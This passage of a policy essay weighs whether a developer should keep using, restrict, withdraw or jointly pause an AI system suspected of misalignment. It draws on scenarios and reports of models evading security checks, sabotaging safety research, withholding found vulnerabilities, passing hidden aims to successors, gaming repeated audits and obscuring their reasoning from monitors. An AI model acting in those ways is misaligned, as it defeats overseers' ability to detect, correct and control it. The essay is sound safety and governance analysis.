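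Americans who make this argument usually have China in mind. The Straits Times reports that the Chinese government has rejected any suggestion of a slowdown and that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have narrowed the gap with the best American models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they warn that American talk of a race could start one. Their view weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because a Chinese company could build a dangerous system while competing for ordinary commercial reasons.

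Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless the leader's continued use lowers the chance that somebody's system causes a disaster. Suppose the leader's system has a 20% chance of doing so and the rival's has a 30% chance, independently of each other. If the leader stops, the total risk is 30%. If both continue, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%. To break even, the leader's continued use would have to reduce the risk from the rival's system from 30% to 12.5%. (The difference is smaller if both systems have the same flaw, because they would then tend to fail in the same circumstances.)

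Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* describes how a lead could reduce the total risk. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can "cash in" part of it to get safety right. He thought the United States could oversee an international safety regime from that position. On this view, any serious safety work depends on having a lead, which is probably the best reason to want one.

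But the lead Aschenbrenner wants is only useful if the leader gives up some or all of it to gain time for safety work. A leader that discovers signs of misalignment and continues at full speed is not using its lead when he meant it to be used. His argument supports building up a lead before there is any trouble, but once those signs appear, it is closer to an argument for slowing down. Rendall and colleagues add that he assumed the government would care about safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

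They also think a country can make its rivals safer without staying ahead of them. No country wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligent system, so any country that learned how to align one would have reason to share the method, and the others would probably adopt it. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

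### "Better dead than Red"

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare the AI race to the Cold War, when the slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to the adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They warn that officials who reason this way could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

Sensible people could arrive at such a figure by comparing two risks. Let *p* be the chance that continuing leads to a loss of control, and *r* the chance that stopping lets the rival dominate. Let *v* be how bad the rival's dominance would be compared with a loss of control, where 1 means equally bad. If we ignore the chance that the rival loses control too, continuing looks better whenever *p* is less than *r* × *v*. If *r* is 50%, an official who considers the two outcomes equally bad would accept almost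 a 50% risk of losing control, while one who considers the rival's dominance a tenth as bad would accept almost 5%. Someone who believes "Better dead than Red" would set *v* above 1.

The answer depends heavily on *v*, which is a political judgement that testing the AI system can't settle. It also depends on who the rival is. When one American company overtakes another, *v* is close to zero for everyone except the company's owners and staff, so almost no risk of losing control would be worth taking to prevent it. An executive who describes a loss of market share as a threat to the nation is in effect assuming a much higher value of *v* than this case supports.

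Hendrycks and colleagues counter with the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set when Manhattan Project scientists feared the first atomic device might ignite the atmosphere. He put the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high. Hendrycks and colleagues want the tolerance for losing control of AI to stay near Compton's figure. They also point out that several powers could take the same gamble, which they call "global Russian roulette". If three powers each accepted an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 27%.

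*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends deterrence over a voluntary halt, with states threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a halt to fail because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. Like people who want to keep using the system, they expect that rivals won't stop on their own, but they disagree with them about how much danger this justifies.

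### Defence

The second argument is about protection from other people's systems:

1. Rivals and criminals will soon have AI systems that can find and exploit weaknesses in software faster than people can repair them.
2. Only a system of similar ability can find and repair those weaknesses first.
3. The leader's only such system is the one it distrusts.
4. So the leader has to keep using it.

In Blaze Media's *The third way* (2026), Samuel Hammond, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it "an incredible fortune" that a friendly American company was first to build a system like Anthropic's Mythos, which could in principle hack into critical infrastructure. He says this gave the United States time to "patch up and harden" its systems before other countries had the same ability.

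Townhall's *Anthropic Just Dropped a Bombshell Report* (2026), a commentary on a conservative American website, makes a similar case, based on Anthropic's account of how hostile groups used its Claude models. One Iranian operator used Claude to collect public data on American naval forces in the Persian Gulf. Townhall concludes that the United States must deploy advanced models for defence before its adversaries get them. But the Iranian operator was already using the American leader's product, so leading hadn't kept the capability out of hostile hands. Leading did let Anthropic see and disrupt the operations, which would have been much harder if the operator had been running a model on his own machines.

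There is good reason to accept the first two premises for some kinds of software. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that power grids and water systems often go unpatched for years because the operators can't interrupt them or the original supplier has gone out of business. Defenders also have to close every weakness, because an attacker needs only one, so a few months' warning is valuable.

The same imbalance makes it dangerous to use a distrusted system for defense. A misaligned system could find a thousand weaknesses, report 999 and keep the last for its own use. Its record would look excellent, but the work its owner assigned would have given it a way to attack. Agent-4 does something worse in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, where it lets hackers steal its weights. Hammond's example doesn't address this problem, since he gives no sign that anyone suspected Mythos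 of working against its owner.

The argument supports using the system to search for weaknesses and propose repairs, which other models and people can check, but it gives no reason to let the system design its own successor.

### Weak evidence

Agent-4's defenders said that the evidence against it was inconclusive, and in the racing ending they won the vote 6–4. Their argument can be put like this:

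1. Apparent signs of misalignment also have ordinary causes, such as a faulty test environment, unclear instructions or a false alarm.
2. The overseers can't yet tell which kind of cause they are dealing with.
3. Stopping has a large and immediate cost.
4. So they should continue until they have better evidence.

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, applied this kind of scepticism to the Hugging Face attack in an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*. Kaplan thinks AI can do a lot of damage but objects to describing it as having intentions. He says OpenAI switched off the models' safety controls for the test, which he considers reasonable, just as one might cut a car's brake line to see what happens. He describes the thousand agents as a single program that OpenAI had set to work on many problems in parallel. In his view, they did not break out;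 the incident was "a total failure of the test environment", and OpenAI was diverting attention from its own negligence.

Kaplan is right that the number of agents sounds more sinister than it was, and that OpenAI's containment was poor. But an overseer doesn't have to settle whether a model has intentions. Unauthorised actions are reason enough to distrust it, just as missing brakes are reason enough to keep a car off the road. Kaplan's charge of negligence strengthens the case for stopping, at least until the developer can build a test environment that works.

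In July, OpenAI did what this argument recommends. It attributed the early trouble to an infrastructure fault and resumed the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. That explanation was reasonable to consider, but OpenAI resumed before ruling out the alternative.

Kaplan's explanation fits the long-horizon model less well, because the model disguised its actions to get past a security check. But it also told the user what it was doing, so excessive persistence is a more plausible explanation than a hidden plan. An overseer could accept that explanation and still want to pause use of the model, as OpenAI did.

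The argument is also weak because waiting for better evidence makes sense only if continued use is likely to produce it, and a misaligned system that understood its position would try to prevent that. Overseers who want to learn more need to change something, for example by questioning isolated copies of the system, because leaving it in its job is a poor way to investigate it.

### Retained influence

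The last argument accepts that the system may be dangerous and looks at what the developer could do for safety if it stays in front:

1. A leading developer has revenue, skilled staff and access to governments.
2. It can use them to pay for safety research and to influence how the whole field behaves.
3. If it stops using its best system, it will lose them to competitors who care less about safety.
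4. So it does more for safety by continuing.

The second premise has some support. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. He would probably have received less support if his company had dropped out of the competition. But his influence had limits, since Trump and the Chinese government both rejected the idea.

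The third premise is doubtful for a short stop. Anthropic lost ground by holding Mythos back, yet it completed a record public offering later in the year. If, as Zuckerberg himself argues, customers prefer models they can trust and courts punish companies for the harm their products do, a careful developer should lose less by stopping than the argument assumes. He was still making this case in late September, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

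However, Zuckerberg's market pressure can only correct faults that customers notice, and customers know little about what a model does inside the company. A misaligned model that seemed trustworthy would sell well, and liability would come too late if a disaster destroyed the company or the courts. Commercial pressure may therefore correct an agent that ignores its instructions but do little about an Agent-4. Withdrawing the best system for a long time, with no date for its return, could also hurt the company far more than any pause in 2026.

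The greatest difficulty with this argument is that every competitor can use it at once. OpenAI and Anthropic can each continue on the grounds that the other would otherwise gain influence, and each may sincerely believe that it is the more responsible of the two. If both do so, both distrusted systems stay in use and neither company gains influence over the other. The argument also has no clear stopping point, because a more capable system brings in more revenue, which strengthens the reason to continue. A developer that relies on the argument should at least say beforehand what safety work the revenue will pay for and what evidence would make it give the revenue up.

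## The case for withdrawing the system

A developer that withdraws its best AI system loses the code, research and security work the system was doing. If a rival is two months behind, the developer will probably lose first place as well. People who would withdraw the system anyway think this lead is worth much less than it looks, because the developer doesn't control the system that produces it.

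### A lead the developer does not control

A strategic lead is useful because the leader can choose what to do with it, such as selling products, defending networks or making the next model safer, and a misaligned system takes that choice away. In the racing ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running to protect its lead over DeepCent, and Agent-4 uses the lead for its own purposes. In *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2022) argues that winning a race is futile for the more careful developers if they have no way to make the result safe enough to survive.

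Inconclusive evidence of misalignment lowers the value of the lead but doesn't eliminate it. If an overseer puts the chance at 40%, the developer can count on only 60% of the benefit it expected, and must still subtract the harm a misaligned system would do.

### Succession

Waiting also makes withdrawal harder. A distrusted system that helps build its successor can pass on its aims, as Agent-4 does with Agent-5 in the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. The developer would then have to withdraw the successor too, and the successor might be better at hiding its aims.

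AI systems already do much of the work of designing their successors, though no company has reported one that can do it alone. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude was therefore producing about six times as much code per engineer as people had two years before, though Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. If Anthropic came to distrust Claude, it could switch the model off in an afternoon, but someone would still have to check the code Claude had written. People may also be out of practice. One Anthropic employee, for example, had not written any code for about five months.

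People still choose the goals, although Claude is improving at this too. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models to suggest a better next step. A second copy of Claude, which knew how each session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. The comparison favoured the models because Anthropic had picked moments where the human had chosen badly, but the results suggest that models are taking over more of the judgement involved in building their successors.

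Evidence about whether the system can be trusted may also get worse over time. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that this is becoming less reliable, because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any down. An overseer who waits for proof could therefore have more to undo and less reliable evidence for deciding whether to undo it.

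On its own, the argument from succession would only justify keeping the system away from research on new models. It supports full withdrawal if the developer can't separate that research from the system's other work. Separating them is difficult when the same system writes most of the company's code.

### What can be undone

A company that loses its lead can try to win it back, but if it loses control of a system more capable than its staff, it may never get a chance to recover. This difference favours withdrawal even when the overseer thinks the system is probably safe.

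The danger also builds up, because the developer faces the same decision with each new model. Suppose each decision to continue carries a 10% chance of losing control for good. A developer that takes this chance with five successive models to stay ahead has a 41% chance of losing control at some point.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, made a similar point when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes him calling the race a "hubristic gamble" and saying that rushing to solve alignment "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". On this view, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to continue, whereas Agent-4's defenders put it on the researchers who wanted to stop.

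*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit in Berkeley, that losing control is the default outcome if anyone soon builds AI that far surpasses humans. The institute wants nobody to build a system that could cause extinction without justified confidence that it won't, and thinks gaining that confidence could take decades of research. It therefore would not need warning signs to stop a system like Agent-4. It also rejects an American race for dominance as unacceptably dangerous and prefers an international halt.

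Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, denies that a lost lead can be recovered. Axios quotes him as saying about China, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." He could be right if AI systems speed up their own development so much that nobody can catch the leader. Barnett and Scher also take permanent authoritarian rule seriously as a catastrophe, but they rate that risk as high in an American race too. China would also gain no lasting advantage from pulling ahead with a system it couldn't control. Bessent's argument is strongest if the Chinese system is obedient and the American one is not, but that is also when the American system most needs to be switched off.

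### Whether it is an arms race

In an arms race, each side does better by building weapons regardless of what the other side does. Grace argues that AI may be different, since the chance that an enemy will build a weapon isn't enough reason to have one that could kill its owner.

She uses a game with two players who each have ten units of wealth. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. So far this is an ordinary arms race. Grace then adds a 50% chance that, if anyone builds, both players lose everything. A player who builds alone pays one unit and has equal chances of gaining ten or losing ten, for an average of −1. The other player loses ten either way. If both build, neither can rob the other, so each pays one unit and has a 50% chance of losing ten, for an average of −6. The leader's result comes first in each cell:

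| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Leader builds | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| Leader holds back | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player does better by doing what the other does. If the rival holds back, the leader gets 0 by holding back and −1 by building, and if the rival builds, the leader gets −10 by holding back and −6 by building. With Grace's other numbers unchanged, this holds for any risk of disaster between 45% and 90%. Below that range the game is an arms race again, and above it nobody should build.

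Grace made up the numbers, and extinction is surely worse than ten times the cost of building. If extinction means a loss of 100 units, a leader whose rival is holding back should also hold back at any risk above about 8%.

If the rival is already building, as DeepCent is, the table instead favors building for the leader too. But this result assumes that being overtaken is as bad as extinction, a loss of ten units, and that a second builder adds no danger. If being overtaken is only a tenth as bad as extinction, the leader loses 5.5 units on average by holding back and 6 by building. If the two systems also fail independently of each other, the chance of disaster when both build rises to 75%, and the average loss from building rises to 8.5. The leader should then hold back unless being overtaken is at least 70% as bad as extinction. Someone who considers Communist rule worse than death would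 still build, but few people would if they were only worried about losing customers to another American company.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, develops Grace's point with an example about two countries. The risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush too. If it isn't, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and a better position if humanity survives may not be worth that. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, in which hunters do best by going after the stag together but settle for smaller prey if they expect the others to desert. A government that assumes its rival will rush can therefore cause the race it fears. But he admits that a rival who doesn't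 believe in the danger would rush regardless.

### A stop that others can believe

If each company wants to do what its rival does, its decision depends heavily on what it expects the rival to do. Promises do little to settle this, because a company that meant to keep using its system could make the same ones. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores complained in September that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Withdrawing a system despite the losses is more believable, since a company that didn't take the danger seriously would have little reason to accept them.

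Coxon's resignation worked this way on a small scale. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two senior colleagues then supported parts of it. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers only had methods to "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

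Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, objected that Coxon never explained what anyone should do about the danger. This is a little harsh, because he did suggest agreements between American laboratories on the pace of development and, if necessary, a temporary ban on making models more capable. But he didn't explain how to achieve either. His resignation shows that he believed what he said but doesn't show that he was right, and the same would be true of a company that withdrew its best model.

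A company's pause would also have to be visible while it lasted, and OpenAI's two-week pause in August was not. Rivals would quickly notice if a company withdrew a model that customers pay for, but not if it withdrew one used only internally.

### Letting oneself be overtaken

The alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* considers an even larger sacrifice, which it calls "self immolation". The roadmap, which its writers call a rough draft, is for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. Its main plan is to keep developing AI until it could take over AI research, then stop and use most of the lead for safety work. The writers think an AI takeover is arguably still the most likely result.

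Under self-immolation, the company stops making its models more capable and lets rivals overtake it. It then puts all its staff and computing power into safety and gives its methods to whichever company gets furthest. The writers also value the signal this would send to governments and competitors. They think it quite plausible that people will one day see self-immolation as the obviously right choice. They compare it to refusing to take part in the Holocaust, which people now see as obviously right even though the Nazis could replace anyone who refused.

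The option doesn't by itself require the company to stop using its existing models. If the company distrusted its best model, it would have to go back to an older one for the safety work.

Grace's second model shows how falling behind on purpose could be the better choice. In it, a rival puts everything into capability and nothing into safety. If you do the same, you have a 50% chance of finishing first. If you put everything into safety, you can't win, but half of your safety work carries over to the rival. An unaligned system has a 7% chance of causing doom. Grace finds that you should put everything into safety, even though the rival is somewhat more likely than you to misuse an aligned system. Roughly, you give up an even chance of winning with an unsafe system and bring the rival halfway to a safe one, which would cut the 7% to about 3.5%. She doesn't think her models are very good,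 and this result depends on the rival using the safety work you give it.

The roadmap raises the same doubt, since competitors may not apply the methods successfully. But it warns that a leader should be wary of this argument because it suits the leader so well.

They are more doubtful that any company would do it, because they expect chief executives to insist on staying ahead. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 supports this doubt. Pachocki promises that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but in the same essay he says OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier. According to Nolan, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra nine days before Pachocki published the essay.

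### If the rival carries on

The most common objection to stopping alone is that the danger moves to the next company. Anthropic has raised this objection too, and according to Fudan University's summary of *When AI builds itself*, it expected a pause by one laboratory to accomplish much less than a joint pause. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the result as a trap in which everyone seems to believe in the risk but nobody believes they can stop alone.

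Withdrawing the system removes the leading company's own contribution to the risk, even though the rival's system stays as dangerous as before. A company that distrusts its own system also has little reason to expect that system to protect people from the rival's.

The rival may also slow down without agreeing to. The roadmap points out that a rival that advances mainly by using leaked models and methods has less to copy when the leader stops, and the leader would then lose almost nothing by slowing down early. The argument doesn't apply to a rival with strong research of its own.

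Carlsmith also mentions a moral reason. A developer might refuse to be the one to destroy humanity, even if it expected someone else to do so. This will not persuade an official who cares only about the total risk, but most people accept something like it. They wouldn't excuse a company for selling a poisonous medicine just because a competitor was about to sell it.

### Weaker tools for the safety team

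Withdrawal could also slow research meant to make AI safe. Pachocki notes that OpenAI's progress on alignment has usually come with general progress in AI, and doubts that, without help from more powerful AI, people will soon understand how models apply their training to new situations.

Anthropic has some evidence of how much help is at stake. It asked Claude agents to find out whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. In a separate test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code run three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast eleven months later. Going back a year to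 a better understood model could therefore mean losing a great deal of help.

But these tasks have scores that people can check. In the first experiment, humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and even then the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Much of alignment research has no such score, and it is the work that a misaligned system has most reason to do badly, as Agent-4 did. A slower model that people understand may produce more research they can use. Researchers can also keep studying the withdrawn system in isolation without having it do any of the research.

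### A false alarm

If the system was loyal all along, the developer gave up its lead for nothing by withdrawing it. The developer still has the weights, so it can put the system back to work when the suspicion clears, but it will have lost the months in between, and customers and staff may have left by then.

Withdrawing the system is also politically risky. Carlsmith warns that badly judged restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. An oversight body that shut down a harmless system would find it harder to win support for the next shutdown, when the evidence might be better. The body can limit this damage by announcing at the start which findings would lead it to restore the system, but it should keep the details of the tests from the system, because a misaligned one could prepare for them.

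## The case for restricted use while the lead lasts

An overseer who can't tell whether an AI system is loyal or misaligned may prefer to delay choosing between withdrawing it and leaving it in its job. Under restricted use, the system keeps a few narrow tasks whose results people can check, staff watch it closely, and the developer uses its lead over the rival to find out what is wrong. *Spending the lead* means giving up some or all of a strategic lead to gain time for safety work.

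The overseer must decide how many months the investigation may take and which permissions the system keeps during it. Each permission the developer removes is likely to slow its research and shrink its lead faster.

### How much time there is to spend

The time available depends mostly on who is willing to make sacrifices for it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts the possibilities into five plans, each with less political will behind it than the one before.

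| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for safety work | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Very little |
| E | Almost nobody | Practically none |

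Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are personal estimates. thezvi reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Greenblatt ranked second for accuracy among 413 entries in AI forecasting in 2025, but one good year of forecasting is weak support for an estimate of takeover risk.

Restricted use while the lead lasts is part of Plan C. It requires only a company whose leaders will accept a costly delay, not a treaty or government money. Greenblatt would prefer Plan A, but thezvi quotes him as saying it "isn't likely to happen". His 2025 analysis recommends working mainly on Plans C and D.

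*AI 2040* keeps the same plan letters but changes some of the plans. Plan A is now a deal with China, Plan B is an attempt to sabotage other countries' projects, and Plan C is called "Burn the Lead". According to thezvi, the world is still mostly following Plan D, an open race.

### When to pause

The alignment roadmap for *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, works out Plan C in detail for a company one to twelve months ahead of its rivals. The company's leaders would slow down for several months to avoid a takeover, but they still lean towards going ahead.

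At first, the company prepares while its models are too weak to threaten it. The next phase begins when AI makes its researchers about three times as fast. By then a model may be capable enough to hide its aims and do serious damage, but it can also help a great deal with safety research. The company keeps improving its models until they have the general ability to take over both AI research and safety research from people. It then pauses and spends most of its lead making the models trustworthy enough for the job. If that succeeds, it carries out what the roadmap calls a handoff, in which people let AI run the project, including making strategic decisions and designing later models.

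The company waits this long because a month of pause yields more safety research when AI can do more of the work. One of the roadmap's estimates puts the speedup in safety research at the speedup in AI research raised to the power 0.6. Safety research would then go about 1.9 times as fast when AI research goes 3 times as fast, and about 5.1 times as fast when AI research goes 15 times as fast. A five-month pause would produce as much safety research as nearly 10 months of unaided work at the earlier point and about 25 months at the later one. Pausing later would also let researchers study a system closer to the ones they are worried about. But nobody knows how fast AI research would be going at the roadmap's stopping point. One of the writers gives an 80% range of 5 to 100 times and says he is pretty uncertain even about that.

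To reach a later, better-equipped pause, the company has to keep using and improving models that may be working against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pausing early leaves a 40% risk of takeover and pausing later leaves 25%. If *q* is the chance of losing control before the later pause, the total risk from waiting is *q* + (1 − *q*) × 25%. Waiting is safer only if *q* is below 20%.

The case for waiting is weaker when overseers already distrust the system, because its help may be worthless. If there is a 50% chance that its help is worthless, in which case pausing later would be no safer than pausing early, the average risk after the later pause rises from 25% to 32.5%. Waiting then makes sense only if *q* is below about 11%.

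The roadmap accepts some risk of losing control early on to gain more time before the handoff. It recommends pausing sooner if the company couldn't keep control of its models up to the planned stopping point, or if it had an unusually large lead. It recommends a longer pause if there is evidence that the models are hiding their aims, and a shorter one if a rival is catching up. An overseer with a distrusted system and a close rival therefore has reason to lengthen the pause and reason to shorten it.

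A formal model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives some support to pausing early. In one set of calculations, a laboratory with a twelve-month lead pauses for twelve months and puts more of its effort into safety. If it retains everything it learns, it does best to start the pause immediately, even when safety work would become three times as productive by the end of the development period. Starting immediately lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 60 percentage points. This result depends heavily on the laboratory retaining what it learns, since a later pause looks better if lessons from a weak model stop applying to a stronger one. The pause also delays every later milestone, and each improvement for customers, by a year.

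In that model, the leader can pause for the full length of its lead and still meet the deadline. The roadmap's company can't use up its whole lead, because the competition continues after the handoff. The AI in charge has to make sure each new model is trustworthy, while a reckless rival can skip the checks. If the safety methods require few enough resources, the leader could share them and hope that rivals adopt them. Otherwise it has to stay ahead, or get the rivals stopped through regulation or sabotage.

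The roadmap presents this plan as the best use of too little time and too few resources, though it says an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome. It says real companies will probably behave much less reasonably. Its guess is that they will push past the stopping point and gradually let AI make the decisions because people have become too slow to follow events, without ever choosing to hand over control.

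The handoff also requires AI that reasons well about questions with no checkable answer. The *AI 2040* team concedes, in a reply posted on its behalf in the Alignment Forum discussion *ai 2040 plan a*, that this may be very difficult and that the team should have thought about it more carefully. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in comments that thezvi reprints, thinks people working with AI on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers. He was writing about Plan A, which gives them years to notice the mistake, whereas Plan C gives them months.

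An overseer can accept the roadmap's argument about time without accepting the handoff. The overseer could use the lead to investigate the system and keep people in charge whatever the result, though research would be slower afterwards.

### Six months ahead

Suppose a developer believes it is six months ahead and wants to keep one month in reserve. It can stop improving its models for five months. The rival meanwhile moves at a steady pace and doesn't depend on copying the leader. If the estimate is wrong by three months in either direction, the same five-month stop ends very differently:

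| Actual lead | Position after five months | Longest stop that keeps one month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Rival 2 months ahead | 2 months |
| 6 months | Developer 1 month ahead | 5 months |
| 9 months | Developer 4 months ahead | 8 months |

Suppose a developer estimates its lead at six months and stops using the system for that long to investigate it. If the lead is actually nine months, the developer has been too cautious and could have investigated for three months longer. It can extend the stop if it learns this in time. If the lead is actually three months, the rival catches up at the end of the third month, while the developer thinks it still has three months left. If the developer discovers the error in month five, the lead is already gone.

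A one-month reserve is therefore too small when the estimate of the lead could be off by three months. To keep a month in reserve even in the worst case, the developer can commit to only two months of use at first. It should run the tests most likely to settle the matter during those two months, then estimate the lead again. If the new estimate rules out a lead of only three months, the developer can extend use to five months.

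By this arithmetic OpenBrain, with its two-month lead in AI 2027, could have spent one month. In the slowdown ending it spends both.

A full stop uses up the developer's lead fastest. If the developer can keep improving its models at half the rival's pace, it loses only half a month of lead each month, so the five-month lead lasts ten months. At three quarters of the rival's pace, it lasts twenty. This is the best practical argument for restricted use, but it holds only if the developer can keep up that pace without giving the system the jobs it least trusts the system to do. A company whose progress comes mostly from the distrusted system would have to choose between a short investigation and weak restrictions.

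### Which permissions to remove

Developers should keep using a distrusted system for work where bad results are easy to spot, such as speeding up code or proposing security repairs that engineers can test.

The roadmap ranks the harms that a misaligned system could do from inside a company, which helps in deciding which permissions to remove first. Planting hidden aims in future models ranks highest, followed by sabotaging safety research. Political influence is third, because people whom the system had won over could turn off safeguards on its behalf. Escape is only fourth, because the company's own datacentres hold far more computing power than an escaped copy could easily find elsewhere.

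This order suggests taking the system off work on its successor first, then off safety research that nobody can check, and then out of any role advising the company's leaders. Many of the restrictions OpenAI introduced in 2026 were meant to keep models off the internet. They were a sensible response to what had happened, but they mainly address the fourth danger on the list.

The roadmap is more permissive. It proposes using closely monitored AI for AI research, security and safety work, on the grounds that people probably could not do enough in the time available without it. But an overseer with specific evidence against one system has reason to be stricter with that system than with the company's other models.

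A distrusted system could be suited to work that helps gain more time. The roadmap proposes using AI to design ways for countries to check that others are keeping an AI agreement. One team can build a method and another can try to defeat it, so the developer doesn't have to rely on the system's claim that the method works. The system could also help demonstrate what dangerous models can do, which might persuade a government to pay for a longer delay.

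Close monitoring takes time as well as computing power. People have to understand the work before the developer relies on it, and the roadmap predicts that this will become the main limit. Past a certain point, a smarter system would produce no more usable research, because it would have to wait for people to understand its work. The developer should therefore plan on getting much less from a restricted system than its raw speed suggests.

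### Quick fixes

A developer that uses its lead to repair the system may remove the warning signs without fixing their cause, as OpenBrain does in the racing ending of AI 2027.

The roadmap raises a similar worry about training a model not to repeat bad behaviour that its developer has caught. The training might only teach the model to avoid getting caught, and it might reveal something about how the developer detects misconduct. The roadmap still considers such training an option when the developer has many other ways of detecting the behaviour or is in a desperate hurry. The second exception is broad, since a company with five months available can nearly always say it is in a hurry.

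People who favour restricted use answer that the restrictions can tighten as evidence comes in, so a failed repair need not be final. Anthropic has published a similar procedure, in which staff audit a model several times as they build it, using several methods. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the approximate cause, go back to an earlier stage of fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour) and try again. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment seems unachievable.

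Going back is better than OpenBrain's method because it can discard the training in which the fault arose. But each new attempt gives a misaligned model another chance to pass the audits. Suppose the audits miss a misaligned model 20% of the time and every attempt produces one. Over five attempts, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Staff would see several failures followed by a pass, just as they would if a repair had succeeded. The developer can reduce this danger by keeping some tests out of the repair process and using them only at the end.

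*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a report on a possible government-run effort, recommends continuously assessing whether the project is on track to control systems smarter than people, and keeping open the option of turning away from rapid development. A developer that keeps using a distrusted system under restrictions needs to do both. However, a promise to tighten the restrictions later is worth little if only a new warning sign can trigger it, because a bad repair would prevent new signs from appearing.

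It would be safer to keep the restrictions until the developer can explain the signs that made it distrust the system. By that standard, OpenBrain would have had to find out why random noise made Agent-4 better at alignment tasks, even if Agent-4 passed later tests. OpenAI required less before restoring access to its long-horizon model, but it knew what that model had done and restored only limited access.

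The lead may shrink to its reserve before an explanation is found. The overseer then faces the original choice between continuing and withdrawing, with less time than at the start but possibly better evidence. The roadmap advises a company that catches a model working against it to tell the public and keep records that would convince even a hostile government or competitor. The company would then use the records to argue for Plan A, since a rival that believes the evidence also has a reason to slow down.

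## The case for slowing down together with rivals

A developer that slows down alone to investigate a distrusted system gradually loses its lead, because the rival keeps working. If the rival slows down too, the same lead lasts longer. Suppose the rival needs two months at full speed to reach the leader's present capability. If both work at a quarter of their usual speed, the rival needs eight months, and the leader's staff have four times as long to find out what is wrong with the system.

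People who favour a joint slowdown think nobody should have to choose between keeping control of a system and keeping the lead. But this works only if the rival agrees to slow down, and the leader believes the rival is doing so, before the lead runs out.

### A pause that spreads

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out how a pause at one company could spread to the others. The scheme has five steps:

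1. Developers or outside auditors test the most capable models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

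During a pause, developers would stop training and releasing such models and stop publishing related research. They would also restrict access to similar models that customers already use. No company went that far in 2026.

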